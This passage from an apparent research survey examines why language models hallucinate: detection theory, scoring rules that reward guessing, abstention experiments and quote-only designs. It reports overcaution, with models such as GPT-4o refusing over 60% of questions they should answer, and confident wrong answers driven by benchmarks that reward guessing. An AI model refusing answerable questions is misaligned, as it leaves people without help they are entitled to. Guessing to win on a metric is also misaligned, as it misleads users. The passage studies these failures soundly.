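In the second version of the game, the adversary shows every possible string, labelled correct or incorrect. A simple detector then works for every countable family. It flags the model if any string labelled incorrect is in G. It never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate. If a model does hallucinate, one of its wrong strings eventually appears with its label, and the detector flags the model from then on.

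This detector recognises only errors that have already been labelled, and it gives one verdict on the whole model. An older theorem of Gold's, restated by Li, Jiang and colleagues, leads to a more useful detector. Given labelled examples of both correct and incorrect strings, a learner can identify the target in any countable family by naming the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually conflicts with a label. Once its guess stops changing, the learner can judge any individual string, including unlabelled ones.

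The labels have to show which string is wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues study pairs in which exactly one string is correct, but the learner doesn't know which. If two candidate languages have no strings in common, one correct example is enough to tell them apart, but no number of pairs with one string from each language is enough. MiniCheck's training data avoids this problem because its labels show which of two similar documents supports a claim.

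Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled errors also let a generator achieve both breadth and validity for every countable family, and they suggest that feedback after pretraining may help in this way. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), training a small generator on 21,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses cut the share of hallucinated responses from 85.5% to 37.7%. The paper's own detector measured both rates, so some of the improvement may reflect errors that the detector missed. The rates also don't measure breadth.

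Developers train most detectors on labelled errors. MiniCheck, LettuceDetect and HalluGuard all learned from both supported and unsupported claims. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because an ordinary binary classifier needs examples of both classes anyway.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports, because correct examples are enough for identifiable families. Other information could also narrow the list of candidates. For instance, the definition of support in an LLM judge's prompt may exclude the permissive standards that correct examples leave open.

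The positive result also assumes perfect labels. If an annotator labels a supported claim as an error and the model would output that claim, the simple detector will flag the model forever, even if it never hallucinates. Errors that pass as correct examples can cause a similar failure. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a family of languages, each containing every string except one. With clean examples, a learner can guess the first string in a fixed order that has not yet appeared, and its guess will eventually settle on the missing string. If one example may be wrong, an adversary can show every string, and the learner cannot tell which one was the error. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so detectors trained on it face this problem, although in practice they only have to be right most of the time.

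### How many examples are enough

Success "in the limit" means success after some finite number of examples, but that number may be impossible to know in advance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings. A learner that guesses the second until it sees an odd-length string will identify the target in the limit. But the adversary can show a million even-length strings first, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess. Labelling those strings wouldn't help, because they are correct in both languages. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs.

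More is known about generation. If the family is finite, a fixed number of examples is always enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) reports how large that number can be. A generator gets stuck when the candidates that fit the examples share only finitely many strings and the adversary has shown them all. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how large a finite overlap can be.

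For regular languages, which machines with a fixed number of states can recognise, an upper bound is

examples needed ≤ a^(s^c)

where a is the number of letters in the alphabet, s is the largest number of states in any of the machines, and c is the number of candidates. With two letters, three states and five candidates, the bound is 2²⁴³, or about 10⁷³. For context-free languages, whose grammars allow nested structures, no program can calculate a bound in every case. The overlap between two such languages can depend on how long a program runs before it stops, so a general method would solve the halting problem. Butoi and Cotterell also show that feedback can reduce some of the computable bounds exponentially, if the learner can ask whether particular strings are valid.

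These bounds allow for the worst possible order of examples, but real training data is not chosen by an adversary. The detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* had an F1 of 0.01 after training on 2,100 labelled examples, 0.70 after 5,300 and 0.95 after 21,000. No one could have derived this curve from the theorems, and it may be quite different for another domain or kind of error.

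### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz's impossibility argument concerns how a model combines what its parts know, rather than what it can learn from examples. It treats components such as attention heads as bidders in an auction. Each component reports its knowledge, and an account charges or credits it for its effect on the answer. The argument sets out four desirable properties:

- **Truthfulness.** Each component does best by reporting what it knows, whatever the others report.
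- **Conservation.** The charges and credits add up to zero.
- **Participation.** No component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality.** The answer is the best one that the reported knowledge supports.

The theorem states that these properties cannot all hold when the components compete over the same knowledge, which typically happens when every component contains the same relevant fact.

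The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. Under certain conditions, truthfulness and optimality together force the charges into a particular form. With two components, A and B, the charges then add up to zero only if

f(B's report) + g(A's report) = total credit for both reports

where f and g can be any functions. Each depends on only one report, because part of a component's charge must not depend on what that component reports. Suppose that A and B hold the same fact, that the answer includes it if either reports it, and that the total credit is 1 if the answer includes it and 0 otherwise.

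| A reports the fact | B reports the fact | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | f(no) + g(no) = 0 |
| Yes | No | f(no) + g(yes) = 1 |
| No | Yes | f(yes) + g(no) = 1 |
| Yes | Yes | f(yes) + g(yes) = 1 |

The four terms add up to 1 if we sum the top and bottom rows, but to 2 if we sum the two middle rows, so no functions can satisfy all the requirements.

A related theorem covers components that report probabilities. Suppose that two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the token that comes next, and the model averages them to 0.7. The components' average log loss is 0.40, and the averaged forecast's loss is 0.36. Karpowicz interprets the difference as confidence that the components did not supply. But the lower loss also means that the averaged forecast predicted this token better than the components did on average, so the difference is hard to count as a fault.

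An operator who wants supported answers has little reason to require all four properties. Karpowicz acknowledges that the proof never uses participation. Conservation is a rule about the account, and a correct, fully supported answer can break it, as when A and B both report a true fact. The account can also balance if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, rather than against every possible report from the others.

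The theorem's conflict also disappears when one available answer contains all the relevant truth, because that answer is then best whatever the components report. This happens, for example, when a visitor asks for the museum's opening year and the passage gives it.

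## Abstention and quotation as ways to avoid hallucination

Several of the impossibility proofs need not apply to a model that may decline to answer, because "I don't know" is not a false statement. OpenAI bases its position that hallucinations are not inevitable on this point. A system that always declines is useless, so a system that makes few or no errors should be judged by its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

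OpenAI also argues that a model does not have to be large to recognize questions it cannot answer reliably. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate which of its answers are reliable. However, the small model avoids errors only because it does not answer any of the questions.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

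Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess at an unknown birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, and abstaining has none, so developers who train or select models for accuracy reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its marking guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

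They show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule in the prompt: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| No scoring rule in the prompt: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Prompt says to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Prompt says to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions. When both models were prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

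An old remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. This is above zero only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 0.75. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and with a penalty of 0 the score is ordinary accuracy.

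Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise, the question doesn't indicate whether a wrong answer loses no points or nine. They acknowledge that real users rarely state such a penalty, though an operator could put one in the instructions that go with every question.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives each model's average score per question without and with this check.

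| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

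The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 28% to 9%, calculated by subtracting the penalised score from the accuracy. It also lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. When errors were penalised, the check also helped if the prompt didn't mention the penalty, as the second column of scores shows. Accuracy rose slightly with the rule stated because that prompt told the models never to abstain, so the system used the second answer to pick the better of the two. Stating the rule lets one system guess when errors aren't penalised and abstain when they are.

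At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to keep their scores from falling below zero.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a similar benchmark, with a penalty of 1, that tells models to answer only if confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported a best score of 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained, which would score zero, would have come fourth. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience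 v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The same answers would score 43 at a penalty of 3 but −29 at a penalty of 9, though the model might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty. It gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% of questions that it did not get fully right. By the same calculation, that share was about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, so Claude Fable 5.2's higher score seems to come from answering more questions correctly rather than from abstaining more readily.

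Other models abstain readily. Two versions of Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. This rate does not measure coverage, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

### Abstaining more without weighing the stakes

A model may abstain more often just because its prompt mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated this effect from that of the threshold stated in the prompt, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point,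 when it should have increased it.

The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so this may be a weakness of small models. It still means a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is accounting for the penalty for an error.

An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted it using labelled answers, and released only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the system answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those. At 90%, it answered only 4% and was right on 89% of those. The labelled answers need to come from the same kind of question that the system will answer. When the labels came from one trivia dataset and the questions from another, the system scored worse at a threshold of 75% than if it had always abstained.

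### How much coverage can survive

Imamura asks how many questions a system can be sure to answer if it always replies and never gives a wrong definite answer. The main example is a formal theory of arithmetic, which proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. The provable and refutable statements are computably inseparable, which means that no program can sort all statements into two groups, with every provable one in the first and every refutable one in the second. This limits how many questions the system can be sure to answer.

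1. Suppose a program says "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. It may abstain on the rest.
2. Put the statements that get a "yes" in one group and all others in a second group.
3. This division separates the provable statements from the refutable ones, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

A system that never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that the theory settles. If there were only finitely many, a table of answers could cover them. A program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually settle any one of these statements. But on a statement that the theory leaves open, the search would never end, and no general rule can stop every such search without also stopping some that would have found a proof.

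The theorem gives no percentage, and infinitely many abstentions can still be rare in use, as can infinitely many errors. The argument also doesn't apply to subjects in which a program can settle every question, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura adds that the existence of a perfect program doesn't mean that a deployed language model will behave like one.

### The decision inside the model

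Models often answer even when their internal signals indicate that a question has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. They compute

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

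The model nearly always answers when the margin is positive. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, but 27% of those questions still had a positive margin.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each part an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, and kept the parts whose gates resisted, about 5% in a typical model. The parts that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

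Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold lowered the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin from 30% to 20%, but it raised wrong abstentions from 32% to about 42%. A small trained classifier that took each part's contribution as a separate input was correct 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the margin alone, and cut wrong abstentions to 13%.

The models therefore contain information about whether a question can be answered, but they do not fully use it when replying. Using it can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. This supports OpenAI's view that part of the problem is behaviour rather than knowledge. But the classifier was wrong on nearly one question in five, and the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

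### Declining when the source has no answer

When the prompt includes a source, the model has to judge whether the passage answers the question, rather than judge what it remembers. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 30 models. It started with 100 questions that all the frontier models in the test could answer from an intact passage. Language models then altered the questions or passages, for example by removing a necessary fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. Some changes were slight enough that a model should still answer. With the museum passage, such a test might delete the price and then ask for it, or give two different prices.

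Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. In a second test with several documents per question, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Models decline more often than these figures suggest, because a refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the right reason from a list of six.

Models that were better at refusing questions they should not answer also tended to refuse more often when they should have answered. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. The altered passages are artificial, and newer models may do better.

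*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only wiki pages as they stood on March 31, 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features documented later. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The searchable pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the correct reply is that the available information doesn't include the answer. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and provides 0 points, when it actually provides 4.

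Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure, because an item missing from the pages may still exist. Similarly, if the passage doesn't mention ship models, it supports neither "the museum has no ship models" nor "the museum holds ship models". An operator who counts every negative reply as an abstention would miss such errors.

One round of retrieval raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting a model request up to two more rounds brought the rate back down in 30 of the 40, to an average of 46.4%, possibly because more searching brings in more related text, which makes a question look answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed with the extra rounds. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

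Telling a model to abstain helps, but less when the sources mislead or conflict. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports Setiawan's finding that an explicit instruction worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction and an automatic gate on three older OpenAI models. The instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering when they should have abstained, but each also declined one of ten answerable questions. The gate released answers that stayed the same over repeated attempts and shared enough words with the source. It released answers to all ten answerable questions, but also to seven of the ten questions on which two sources disagreed, because the model had picked one side and kept repeating it.

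### Answering only in quotations

A stricter design lets a system return only exact quotations from the source or decline. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a library of more than 100,000 papers on computational linguistics. A search finds passages, a model selects the relevant parts, and the user sees only those. A program can confirm that each quotation is exact by comparing characters, which is far more reliable than any detector that has to judge meaning.

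An exact quotation guarantees only that the words appear in the source. Suppose the museum passage says, "Adults pay 12 euros, but children under 6 enter free." The quotation "Adults pay 12 euros" is exact, but it misleads a parent who asked about family prices. A short quotation can even reverse the source's meaning. If a passage says that some guidebooks wrongly claim the museum is free, a system could quote only the words "the museum is free." Quoting whole sentences reduces this risk, but the next sentence may still contain an exception. When sources conflict, an exact quotation from one of them can mislead in the same way as the answers Hintsanen's gate released.

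Choosing what to quote is also hard. Recski and colleagues had researchers mark the relevant text in 100 query-passage pairs. The best system, a small classifier, had an F1 of 0.54 for selecting the same words, and the best language model had 0.49. A low score means that the system left out relevant words or included irrelevant ones, not that it invented content. The task is also partly subjective. For one query, whose source paper the search had not found, the annotators kept a single 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character passage and about three-quarters of another passage.

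Quotation also lowers coverage, because many useful answers are not written in the source. If a visitor asks what two adults and a four-year-old would pay, the answer is 24 euros, a figure that the museum passage doesn't contain. A quoting system can show the prices and leave the visitor to add them up. It can't summarise a long report in new words, translate it or combine two facts into a conclusion.

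*MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, uses a looser rule that its developers call a "quote-or-abstain contract". Its reading component must find a supporting sentence before it gives an answer. This could allow more coverage than pure quotation, since an answer can go beyond the quoted words. But a real quotation may not support the answer, so someone still has to check whether it does, either by reading or with a detector.

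### Which assumptions of the proofs still hold

A very simple program shows that a grounded system can avoid making unsupported claims. It looks for a sentence in the source that shares a word with the question and quotes it with its location. If there is no such sentence, it declines to answer. The program always finishes, and it asserts only that the source contains the quoted sentence. It would often choose an unhelpful sentence, so it doesn't show that a useful system can avoid unsupported claims.

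The proofs do not contradict this example, because each rests on at least one assumption that grounded tasks can avoid.

| Proof | Assumption | With a source and the option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | The truth can be whatever the model does not answer | The source determines which answers it supports |
| Halting problem | The system must answer every question of an undecidable kind | Such questions are rare, and the system can decline them |
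| Singleton bound | The model must recall facts that follow no pattern, and abstains no more often than its training text | The source can supply the fact, or the model can decline |
| Breadth against validity | The generator must be able to produce every valid output | One supported answer is enough |
| Detection from correct examples | The detector never sees a labelled error | Developers can label errors |

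*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the diagonal argument as a reason to add retrieval and human oversight. The argument still applies when only retrieval is added, because a model combined with a fixed collection of documents is still a computable function, as is a model combined with a detector. It stops applying only when the task changes to reporting what the documents support.

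The more general theorem by Kalai and colleagues still applies to prompts that contain a source, but it sets a high minimum error rate only for models that often confuse unsupported responses with supported ones. The refusal tests suggest that models still often do this when passages conflict or do not contain the answer.
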